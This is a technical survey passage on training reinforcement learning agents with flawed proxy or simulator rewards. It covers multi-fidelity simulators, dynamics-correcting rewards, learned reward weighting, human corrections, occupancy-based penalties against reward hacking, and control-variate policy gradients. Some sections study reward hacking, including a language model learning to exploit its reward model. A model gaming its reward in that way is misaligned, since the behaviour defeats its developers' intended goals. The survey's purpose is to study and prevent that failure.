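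Zhu and Kang found the same weakness with human mistakes. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original answers were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

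## Training on a corrected, reweighted or constrained proxy reward

If a scorer makes mistakes at the same rates everywhere, a developer can measure those rates and correct for them. Simulator rewards are harder to correct because they tend to be right in some situations and wrong in others, and nobody knows all the errors. Methods that keep such a reward in training need a different assumption, for example that the reward never undervalues an action by much, that only the simulator's dynamics are wrong, that some true rewards are available to check it against, or that it is accurate for the behaviour of an existing policy.

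### Cheap values as upper limits

A simulator can rule out bad actions before a robot tries them, as long as it never underestimates their value by much. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) arranges simulators in order of increasing fidelity, ending with the real world. At each level, the algorithm estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This estimate plus a tolerance β becomes an upper limit on the value of the same action at the next level. There, the algorithm always takes the action with the highest limit and, after enough trials, replaces the limit with a measured value. It stops exploring when it has already measured the action with the highest figure.

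In their simplest example, an agent chooses once among five actions and needs 20 trials to measure each one.

| Level | Average rewards of the five actions | Trials used |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 100 |
| Better simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 80 |
| Real world | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 40 |

With simulators, the agent needs 40 real trials instead of 100, because only the first two actions still look best after it uses the better simulator.

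The method requires that, for every state and action,

$$Q^*_{\text{target}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{cheap}}(s,a)\le\beta.$$

If this condition holds, Cutler and colleagues define the simulator's fidelity as $-\max_{s,a}|Q^*_{\text{cheap}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{target}}(s,a)|$, so smaller errors mean higher fidelity. If it fails for even one state and action, the fidelity is −∞. The condition limits only how much the simulator can undervalue an action, because an agent can correct an overvalued action after some real trials but may never try the best action if it is undervalued. According to Cutler and colleagues, real simulators often overvalue actions. In their simplest car simulator, for instance, every manoeuvre works perfectly.

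They tested the method on a task where an agent had to cross a plane with a puddle that carried large penalties. The lowest-fidelity simulator had no puddle, and the next one had a puddle with a gap in it, so both rewards were too high in places but never too low. The false gap hurt performance at first. The algorithm then sent what it had measured in the full puddle back to the simulators and planned again in them. Over 1,000 runs, it needed fewer than half as many samples from the full puddle as a method that only passes values from lower-fidelity simulators to higher ones.

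They also trained a radio-controlled car to drive fast laps, using two simulators. When the car chose one radius and two speeds for a whole run, it had 125 possible settings, and testing each twice would have taken 250 real runs. Both the two-way and one-way methods found the best setting within 60 real runs, and the two-way method used fewer than half as many as the one-way method. When the car chose a speed and radius for each segment of the track, the two-way method needed 35% fewer real samples, averaged over three learning runs.

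### What an inverted reward does to the limits

Suppose the simulator in the five-action example returns the exact negative of the real reward, so the simulated rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.1. The best action's simulated reward is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6 too low, so the condition fails for any β below 1.6. With β = 0.5, the limits are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The agent tries the fifth action, which is the worst, measures 0.1, and never switches because every other limit is lower.

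With β = 1.6, the condition holds and the limits are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5. The agent now finds the best action, but it tries the worst one first and the best one last, so it needs all 100 real trials, as many as it would need without the simulator.

Some inverted rewards pass the test even with zero tolerance. The car's reward was the negative of the time each segment took, with a large penalty for leaving the track, so its exact negative is always positive and overvalues everything. The limits would then be highest for the slowest driving, and the car would have to try the slow settings before the fast ones. The condition therefore protects the final policy but doesn't ensure the simulator is useful.

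When a reward is wrong only in places, what matters most is whether it is too high or too low there. A simulator that gives a bonus for an empty grip makes the robot waste some real trials, while one that fails to register certain lifts can keep the robot from ever finding the best policy. A large β protects against this but weakens all the limits, and the smallest safe β depends on real values the robot hasn't learned yet.

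### Adjusting the reward for wrong dynamics

Other methods train the policy in the simulator and lower the reward for transitions that are unlikely in the target environment. The best-known is DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), which Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, derived from a matching problem. They define an ideal distribution of runs in the target environment, in which a run's probability is proportional to its probability under the target dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. They then look for the policy whose runs in the cheap environment come closest to this distribution, measured by KL divergence. This is the same as maximizing

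$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cheap}}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\mathcal{H}_\pi(s_t)\Bigr],\qquad \Delta r=\ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_{\text{cheap}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is larger when the policy varies its actions more.

Suppose a certain grip succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator but only 30% of the time on the real arm. Each simulated success gets a correction of ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10, and each simulated failure gets ln(0.7/0.1) = +1.95. On average, the correction lowers the grip's reward by 0.79 per simulated attempt, so training favors a grip that works in both environments.

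DARC estimates the correction without modelling the dynamics. It trains one classifier to tell from a whole transition $(s,a,s')$ whether it came from the target or the cheap environment, and another to do the same from $(s,a)$ alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{P(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{P(\text{cheap}\mid s,a,s')}-\ln\frac{P(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{cheap}\mid s,a)}.$$

Subtracting the last term is necessary, since a transition may look typical of the simulator only because the policy has visited that state more often there.

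Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots that had a disabled joint in the target environment but not in the auxiliary one, and on a fourth task with an obstacle only in the target environment. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat training in the target environment while using a fifth to a tenth as much target data. In another test, the task reward was zero, and episodes ended when a humanoid fell in the target environment but not in the auxiliary one. DARC still learned to keep the humanoid upright for nearly the whole episode, because its reward correction penalized falling.

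DARC doesn't correct errors in the task reward, because its classifiers take states and actions as input but not rewards. If the proxy is $\hat r=r+e$, DARC trains on $r+e+\Delta r$. In a simulator with perfect physics, $\Delta r$ is zero everywhere, and the policy trains on the uncorrected proxy plus the entropy bonus. If that proxy is the exact negative of the true reward, the policy learns to fail at the task. More target data wouldn't help, because DARC uses target data only to train the classifiers and updates the policy only on simulated steps. Eysenbach and colleagues explicitly assume that the two environments have the same reward function.

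Even a scaling error, which is normally harmless, matters here. If the proxy is ten times the true reward, $\Delta r$ stays the same size, so the penalty for exploiting the simulator's physics is only a tenth as large relative to the reward.

PAR, a later method, also subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, describes PAR as training two encoders on target data only. One turns a state into a list of numbers, and the other uses a state and action to predict that list for the next state. For a simulated transition, the gap between the prediction and the encoded next state measures how much the transition differs from the target environment's dynamics, and PAR subtracts β times this gap from the reward. The encoders don't use the reward either, so PAR also leaves $e$ in place.

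Both DARC and PAR have weaknesses even when the rewards agree. DARC's guarantee assumes that the best target policy would earn about as much reward in the cheap environment as in the target environment. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) notes that this may fail when the dynamics differ a lot, and found that DARC's policies then did much worse in the target environment. In a gridworld from *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023), DARC's agent got stuck in a room because its correction penalized a few mismatched moves on the way out, even though the states they led to were about equally good in the target environment. *DADiff* (2026) found that PAR's performance dropped when the dynamics were random. It attributes this to PAR's assumption of a single representation of the outcome for each state and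 action, whereas a random environment has many possible outcomes.

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) replaces the recorded action and reward in each auxiliary transition with the outputs of a model trained on target data, and keeps only transitions that fit the target dynamics. This method consistently beat earlier ones on fixed datasets. It could in principle also repair a misspecified reward, since the new rewards come from a model of the target environment, but the experiments varied only the dynamics and the quality of the data.

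### Learning how much weight the proxy deserves

If the true reward is available during training, it can show whether a proxy helps. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, start with a primary reward $r_p$, which expresses the real goal but may be rare, and an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which a designer adds as a hint. In this report's terms, these are the true reward and a proxy. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on a learned mixture,

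$$r_\phi=u_\phi+v_\phi\,r_p+w_\phi\,r_{\text{aux}}.$$

The weights $v_\phi$ and $w_\phi$ can differ from state to state, and $u_\phi$ can add a bonus or penalty for any state and action. The adjustable parameters φ determine all three.

An inner loop trains the policy on $r_\phi$ until its parameters settle at $\theta(\phi)$. An outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to raise the policy's score $J(\theta(\phi))$, which counts only the primary reward. The auxiliary reward therefore affects the score only through the inner loop's training. The outer loop also adjusts the inner loop's discount factor, with a small penalty on high values. The penalty favours mixtures that reward good actions soon after they happen and discourages the trivial solution of ignoring the auxiliary reward.

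To adjust φ, the outer loop needs to know how a change in the reward would change the *result* of training. Let $g(\theta,\phi)$ be the inner loop's policy gradient, which is zero once the policy has settled. It must stay zero if φ changes slightly and the policy settles again, so

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}=0,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\phi}=-\Bigl(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\Bigr)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}.$$

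Multiplying this by $\partial J/\partial\theta$, the ordinary policy gradient for the primary reward, gives the direction in which to change φ. For large networks, BARFI approximates the inverse so that time and memory grow only linearly with the number of parameters.

The earlier choice between two grips makes the result easier to interpret. Let the policy choose grip A with probability $p$, and let A's average reward exceed B's by $d_p$ under the primary reward and by $d_{\text{aux}}$ under the auxiliary one. If the policy trains on $r_p+\phi\,r_{\text{aux}}$, with a mild penalty that keeps θ finite, then

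$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{h}\,d_p\,d_{\text{aux}},$$

where $h=-\partial g/\partial\theta$ is positive at a stable solution. The weight rises if the two rewards prefer the same grip and falls if they disagree. It can also fall below zero, which turns an exactly inverted proxy into a second copy of the true reward.

The sign of this update depends on $d_p$, which the outer loop must estimate from true rewards. With only a few true runs per update, this estimate is as unreliable as the policy gradient was in the earlier example. If the true reward almost never appears, the outer loop has no signal for estimating $d_p$.

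Gupta and colleagues illustrate the method with a gridworld that gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal in a corner. A misleading auxiliary reward gives 50 each time the agent enters the central square, as if this were progress. Without discounting, three visits to the central square are worth more than the goal, so an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards can do best by entering that square repeatedly. BARFI learned values of $w_\phi$ that turned the bonus into a penalty, and its agent went to the goal.

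They also tested it on two standard control tasks. CartPole gives up to 500 points for balancing a pole on a cart, and MountainCar gives up to 1 point for driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

| Task | What the auxiliary reward encourages | Sum of both rewards | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Copying a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole | Copying a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
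| MountainCar | Copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | High speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

On CartPole, BARFI did slightly worse than the simple sum when the hint was good and far better when it was bad. Potential-based shaping failed in three of these four cases because its guarantee covers only potentials that depend on states, and the hints depended on actions. In a harder task, a simulated running robot received a small penalty for using its motors. When Gupta and colleagues multiplied this penalty by four, only BARFI and a variant that uses more memory still learned to run.

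In all of these tests, the two rewards came from the same environment, and the agent received the primary reward at every step. The results therefore show robustness to a bad proxy reward, but they don't show that fewer trials are needed in the target environment. To use BARFI with a simulator, a developer would have to run each new policy in the target environment often enough to tell whether the last change of weights had helped. BARFI also starts with a warm-up period in which it trains on the plain sum of the two rewards, so a harmful proxy has its full effect at first.

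### Adding corrections from people

When no true reward is available, people can sometimes say what the agent should have done. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, show a person short segments of the agent's behaviour. For each segment, the person may pick one state and name a better action, or make no correction. Neither the person nor the proxy reward has to be right all the time.

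The agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and takes the one with the highest value. A correction $a^L$ in state $s$ adds the loss

$$\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^L,a)\bigr]-Q(s,a^L),$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the corrected action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose a faulty proxy has led the agent to value pushing the cube at 4 and lifting it at 3. If a person chooses lifting and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when lifting is worth at least 0.5 more than pushing.

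The method, ICoPro, repeats three phases. It collects behaviour and corrections, trains on the corrections alone until the agent's choices match most of them, and then trains on the proxy reward and the corrections together. In the last phase, ordinary value learning spreads the effect of a correction to earlier states, because a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it. To reduce the number of questions people must answer, ICoPro also uses the agent's own current choices as labels wherever nobody has given a correction.

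Jiang and colleagues found that, on Atari games and simulated highway driving, the combination followed human preferences better than their baselines and needed less data. They argue that the two signals are usually wrong in different states, so each can correct the other's errors. This assumption would fail if the proxy were inverted everywhere. People would then have to correct the agent in almost every state, and in the states they hadn't reached, the automatic labels would repeat the choices the agent had learned from the proxy.

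### Relying on the proxy only near a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this observation into a definition and a bound. Below, $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ the proxy, and $r$ the correlation between them.

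The bound depends on a policy's occupancy $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the share of its time that π spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The average reward $J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R]$ equals the usual return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy and $\mu_0$ its occupancy. $\hat R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with $R$, over the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits, is $r>0$. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than $\pi_0$.

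To derive the bound, subtract from each reward its mean under $\pi_0$ and divide by its standard deviation under $\pi_0$ ($\sigma_R$ or $\sigma_{\hat R}$). Call the results $Z$ and $\hat Z$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $\hat Z-rZ$. Under $\pi_0$, it has mean zero and variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. For another policy π, its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat Z-rZ]=\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_0}\,(\hat Z-rZ)\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

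The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the χ² divergence measures how far π's behaviour is from that of $\pi_0$. Rearranging gives the result of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

An increase in proxy reward guarantees an increase in true reward only if it exceeds a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the reference policy.

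### How the guarantee runs out

Suppose the robot arm takes just one of three actions. Lifting the cube has a true reward of 3, pushing it 1, and closing the gripper on nothing 0. The proxy gives the same rewards for lifting and pushing, but 5 for an empty grip. The reference policy lifts 50% of the time, pushes 49% and makes an empty grip 1%. Because empty grips are so rare, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under this policy is high, at 0.88.

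| Lifts | Pushes | Empty grips | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 4.3 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 9.0 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 24.5 | 1.96 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 99 | 2.96 | −2.10 | −1.99 |

The proxy reward improves with every row, while the guarantee shrinks and then turns negative. By that point there is an actual loss, and the bound almost equals it. The bound penalizes empty grips heavily because the reference policy rarely makes them. Raising their share from 1% to 100% by itself adds about 98 to χ².

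Since the true reward is unknown outside the reference policy's behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues propose to maximize the right-hand side of the bound. This amounts to maximizing

$$J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In the example, the best policy for this objective lifts about 94% of the time and makes an empty grip about 6% of the time. Its true gain is 0.83 out of a possible 1.01. The penalty doesn't remove the proxy's error, and the policy still makes more empty grips than the reference.

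The penalty stays large even for good proxies. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44 for 0.9, and 0.14 for 0.99. Estimating $r$ requires true rewards, but only for steps that the reference policy takes, and these rewards are often the easiest to collect. If a developer fits the proxy to them and the proxy's mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

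The bound doesn't guarantee improvement in some cases where training could help. The χ² divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so the guarantee doesn't cover new behaviour, even when it is better. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the bound can't rise above zero. Maximizing the bound in such a task still prevents harm.

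The exact negative of the true reward has a correlation of −1 with it, so it doesn't count as a proxy under the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude it on purpose, because they think of reward hacking as the failure of a measure that once seemed reasonable. A developer who measured a negative correlation could reverse the proxy's sign and apply the bound to the result. A reward that is right for the reference policy's usual behaviour but inverted elsewhere is harder to detect because its correlation is high, and only the distance penalty protects against it.

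### Why small changes in actions can be unsafe

Developers of language models usually penalize distance from a reference policy by using KL divergence to compare the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind can guarantee an improvement in every task. Their counterexample includes a good state that the reference policy leaves with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With γ = 0.99, this probability is 1%. If another policy leaves with probability 2%, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions in that state is only about 0.004, but the second policy spends a third less time there. If the state it moves to has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, the second policy gains on the proxy and loses on the true reward. A penalty based on occupancy would reflect this shift because occupancy measures how much time a policy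 spends in each state.

Training language models from human preferences usually treats a whole response as one action. The two kinds of penalty then coincide, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. They can differ when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its actions affect its later inputs.

χ² also punishes unusual behaviour more than KL divergence does. If a policy makes some behaviour $k$ times as common as it was in the reference policy, the KL penalty on that behaviour grows with $\ln k$ and the χ² penalty with $k$. In the robot example, an empty grip that becomes 100 times as common contributes about 4.6 per occurrence under KL and about 100 under χ².

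### The experiments with occupancy penalties

Computing occupancies directly is infeasible for large tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The network's output estimates $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_0)$. They use this estimate to calculate the penalty, subtract the penalty from the proxy reward at each step, and train the policy on the result with PPO.

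They used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators from the study by Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task they swapped the true and proxy rewards, so the true reward is patient health and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. They added a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes and a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered. They also trained a language model on a small learned reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the best penalty strength for each method.

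| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

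Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference, although each proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under that reference. The χ² penalty on occupancy improved performance in all five tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the gain was about 85% of that from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it was only 11%, rising to 21% with the best variant, a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone. Good policies in that task may differ too much from the reference for any such penalty to allow them. The gridworld result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the reference policy by training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions.

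The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. In the insulin task, the χ² penalty gave a true reward of −47.5 thousand at a strength of 0.01, but −164 thousand at 0.0005 and −113 thousand at 0.05, both worse than the reference policy. In theory, a stronger penalty should hold the policy closer to the reference, so the failure at 0.05 probably comes from approximations in training. In the traffic task, halving the best strength left the median almost unchanged but raised the standard deviation between runs from 0.06 to 30 thousand, because some runs exploited the proxy again. A developer therefore needs at least a few measurements of the true reward to set the penalty, even though the policy never trains on it.

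For the language model, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than KL in the median run, but it was more reliable. A separate model judged the trained model's responses against the reference policy's. With χ², the trained model won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons in all five runs. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but in one run the trained model won only 11.9% because it had learned to exploit the reward model. The "true" reward was itself a learned model, and a policy trained on it for long enough exploited it too, so Laidlaw and colleagues left the last cell of the table empty.

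## Using cheap data only to reduce variance

Penalties, learned weights and corrected rewards all train the policy on some version of the proxy reward. Multi-fidelity policy gradients instead use the auxiliary runs only as a control variate, to estimate how far the few target runs were from typical and adjust the gradient estimate by that amount.

### Correcting an unlucky sample

Suppose a town council wants to estimate average household electricity use but can afford to read the meters in only ten homes. Those homes use an average of 4,400 kWh a year. According to the council's register of floor areas, they average 120 m², while all homes in the town average 100 m². Larger homes tend to use more electricity, so 4,400 is probably too high. If each additional square metre goes with an extra 25 kWh a year, a better estimate is 4,400 − 25 × 20 = 3,900 kWh.

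Floor area is the control variate here. The register doesn't have to be accurate. If it overstated every home's area by 15 m², both averages would rise by 15 m² and the correction would stay the same. A quantity that falls as electricity use rises would also work, with the sign of the correction reversed.

In general, let $X$ be the quantity of interest and $Y$ a correlated quantity with a known mean $\mu_Y$. For any fixed number $c$,

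$$Z=X+c\,(Y-\mu_Y)$$

has the same mean as $X$, because the bracket averages zero. If ρ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$, the variance of $Z$ is

$$\sigma_X^2+2c\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y+c^2\sigma_Y^2,$$

which is lowest at $c^*=-\rho\,\sigma_X/\sigma_Y$. Substituting this value leaves $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_X^2$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

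A poor choice of $c$ can add variance. Setting $c$ to $k$ times its best value multiplies the original variance by $1-\rho^2(2k-k^2)$, so twice the best value gives no reduction at all. Using the best value with the wrong sign increases the variance by $3\rho^2$ times its original value.

### A forerunner for tables of values

*Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) applies this idea to an agent that keeps a table with one value for each state and action. To estimate a value, the algorithm averages the returns of the target runs that pass through that state and action. It also computes the return of the same runs under the cheap reward and uses this second return as the control variate, estimating its mean from many separate runs in the cheap environment. Khairy and Balaprakash prove that the number of target runs sufficient for a given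 accuracy is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$.

The method of Cutler and colleagues requires a limit on how much the simulator undervalues any action, whereas Khairy and Balaprakash's algorithm requires only a correlation, which it estimates from the data.

If only the reward is wrong, rescoring the target runs with the proxy reward gives a correction that averages zero. This is the case in one of Khairy and Balaprakash's test tasks, where an agent designs a neural network piece by piece. The true reward is the network's accuracy after 200 passes through its training data, and the proxy is its accuracy after 10. If the dynamics also differ, the rescored runs still follow the target dynamics, while the separate runs follow the auxiliary dynamics. Their average returns can then differ even with unlimited data, so the correction may not average zero. Khairy and Balaprakash call their estimate unbiased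 in this case too, but that doesn't follow.

### The multi-fidelity policy gradient

Liu, Neary and colleagues extended control variates from tables to policies with adjustable parameters. They summarize each run by one number, its learning signal:

$$X=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl(G_t-b(s_t)\bigr)\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Differentiating $X$ with respect to θ, with the returns and the baseline held fixed, gives the run's REINFORCE gradient estimate, apart from minor differences in weighting. Each update then has five steps:

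1. Run the current policy $n$ times in the target environment.
2. For each target run, make one coupled run in the cheap environment, with the same starting state and the same random draws for the policy.
3. Make $N$ further cheap runs, independent of the others, and average their learning signals to get $\hat\mu$.
4. Estimate $c$ from the $n$ pairs of coupled runs and from the pairs of earlier updates.
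5. Change θ in the direction

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\Bigl[X_i^{\text{target}}+c\,\bigl(X_i^{\text{cheap}}-\hat\mu\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In their main experiments, an update used 100 target steps, 100 coupled cheap steps and 9,000 independent cheap steps.

The coupled and independent cheap runs have the same expected learning signal, so for a fixed $c$ the second term averages to zero and the expected update equals the target gradient. This holds for any reward or dynamics in the cheap environment. Pooled training lacks this guarantee, because an inverted proxy with enough data reverses the expected update.

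### Why an inverted reward can still help

The remaining variance depends on $\rho^2$, so a correlation of −0.9 is as useful as one of 0.9. Suppose the simulator has perfect, deterministic physics but its reward is the exact negative of the true one. Without a baseline, each coupled run then has the learning signal $X^{\text{cheap}}=-X^{\text{target}}$. The correlation is −1 and the best coefficient is +1, which gives

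$$X^{\text{target}}+\bigl(-X^{\text{target}}-\hat\mu\bigr)=-\hat\mu.$$

The noise of the individual target run cancels, leaving the average signal of the independent cheap runs with its sign reversed, which is a precise estimate of the true signal. The target runs are still essential because we can only learn that the sign needs reversing by comparing them with their cheap counterparts.

If the two learning signals are uncorrelated, the best $c$ is zero and the cheap runs contribute nothing. However, the signals can be correlated even when the cheap reward has nothing to do with the task, because both contain the policy's action probabilities. In the earlier two-grip example, the gradient estimate from one attempt had a variance of 0.1225. Suppose the cheap environment gives a reward of 1 for every attempt. Its gradient estimate is then +0.5 for grip A and −0.5 for grip B. With the best coefficient,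 −0.5, adding this signal cuts the variance to 0.06 and is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the true reward.

An ordinary baseline may therefore provide part of the benefit of a cheap environment without it. When Liu, Neary and colleagues negated the cheap reward, none of the methods they tested used a baseline, so any benefit in that test could come partly from this effect. They note that a version with baselines would have to learn separate state values for the two environments.

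### The cost of estimating the cheap mean

The council knew the average floor area exactly, but $\hat\mu$ is itself an estimate, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{cheap}}/N$. The update multiplies it by $c$, so it adds $c^2\sigma^2_{\text{cheap}}/N$. With $c=-\rho\,\sigma_{\text{target}}/\sigma_{\text{cheap}}$, the total is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{target}}\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N}\right].$$

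Take $n=10$ target runs, $N=1{,}000$ independent cheap runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{target}}=1$. Without cheap data, the variance is 0.1.

| Correlation ρ | Noise left from target runs | Noise from the cheap mean | Total variance | Target runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0910 | 0.0001 | 0.0911 | 11 |
| −0.9 | 0.0190 | 0.0008 | 0.0198 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 337 |

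At ρ = −0.9, the variance falls about fivefold. At ρ = 0.3, it falls by only 9%, about as much as adding one target run would achieve. More cheap runs wouldn't change this much, since nearly all of the remaining noise comes from the target runs. Noise in the cheap mean matters only when the correlation is very high or $N$ is small. With this choice of $c$, the correction reduces variance only if $N$ is larger than $n$. A developer with few cheap runs should multiply $c$ by $N/(N+n)$, which is 0.99 in the example.

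### Making the runs correlate

Two separate runs of the same policy usually produce nearly unrelated learning signals because the policy happens to choose different actions in each. Liu, Neary and colleagues list six sources of chance in a pair of runs: the starting state, the policy's choices, and the transitions and rewards of each environment. An algorithm can share the starting state and the policy's choices between the two runs, but it usually can't control the transitions or rewards.

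The program draws all the random numbers for a run in advance and uses them to choose the policy's actions in both environments. For a continuous action, the policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the action is the mean plus the standard deviation times the random number. If the number is 1.2 and the policy outputs a mean of 2.0 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm for the real arm, the arm moves 2.6 cm. If the simulated arm has drifted to a slightly different position, where the mean is 1.8 cm and the standard deviation is the same, it moves 2.4 cm. Both movements are 1.2 standard deviations above their means. For a choice among a few actions, the program adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each action's log-probability and takes the action with the highest sum. This selects each action with the probability the policy assigns to it, and reusing the numbers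 usually selects the same action in both environments.

The program then resets the simulator to the target run's starting state and replays the same random numbers. Some simulators don't allow this. Liu, Neary and colleagues left a four-legged robot out of their experiments because its reward and observations depended on contact forces they couldn't reset reliably.

Coupling removes only the noise that the runs share. In the grip example, suppose the simulator is perfect, the baseline is 0.5, and chance decides whether each grip succeeds. Coupled attempts choose the same grip, but success is drawn separately in each environment. The gradient estimate averages 0.05 for either grip, so the choice of grip doesn't predict whether the estimate will be high or low. The correlation is therefore zero, and the control variate doesn't help even though the simulator is perfect. If success depended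 instead on where the cube started, the shared starting state would make the two outcomes agree, and the correlation would be high.

Differences in dynamics also weaken the correlation, because the two runs gradually diverge and the policy then responds to different situations. In a long run, one robot may fall while the other keeps walking.

### The convergence theorem

Liu, Neary and colleagues prove that after $K$ updates with step sizes $\alpha_k$,

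$$\min_{k\le K}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta_k)\rVert^2\le\frac{J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_1)+(1-\rho^2)\,\dfrac{\sigma^2L}{2}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k^2}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\alpha_k-\frac{\alpha_k^2L}{2}\Bigr)}.$$

Here $J(\theta^*)$ is the best possible return in the target environment, $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate from target data alone, and $L$ bounds how quickly the true gradient changes with θ. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, a bounded and smoothly changing $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and a correlation of magnitude at least ρ for every policy. The gradient tends to zero as training continues.

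Setting ρ = 0 gives the bound for training without cheap data. The correlation reduces only the noise term, which is one of two terms in the numerator. If the two terms were equal at ρ = 0, a correlation of 0.9 would lower the bound by about 40%. Both are upper bounds, so the lower one doesn't prove that training with cheap data is faster.

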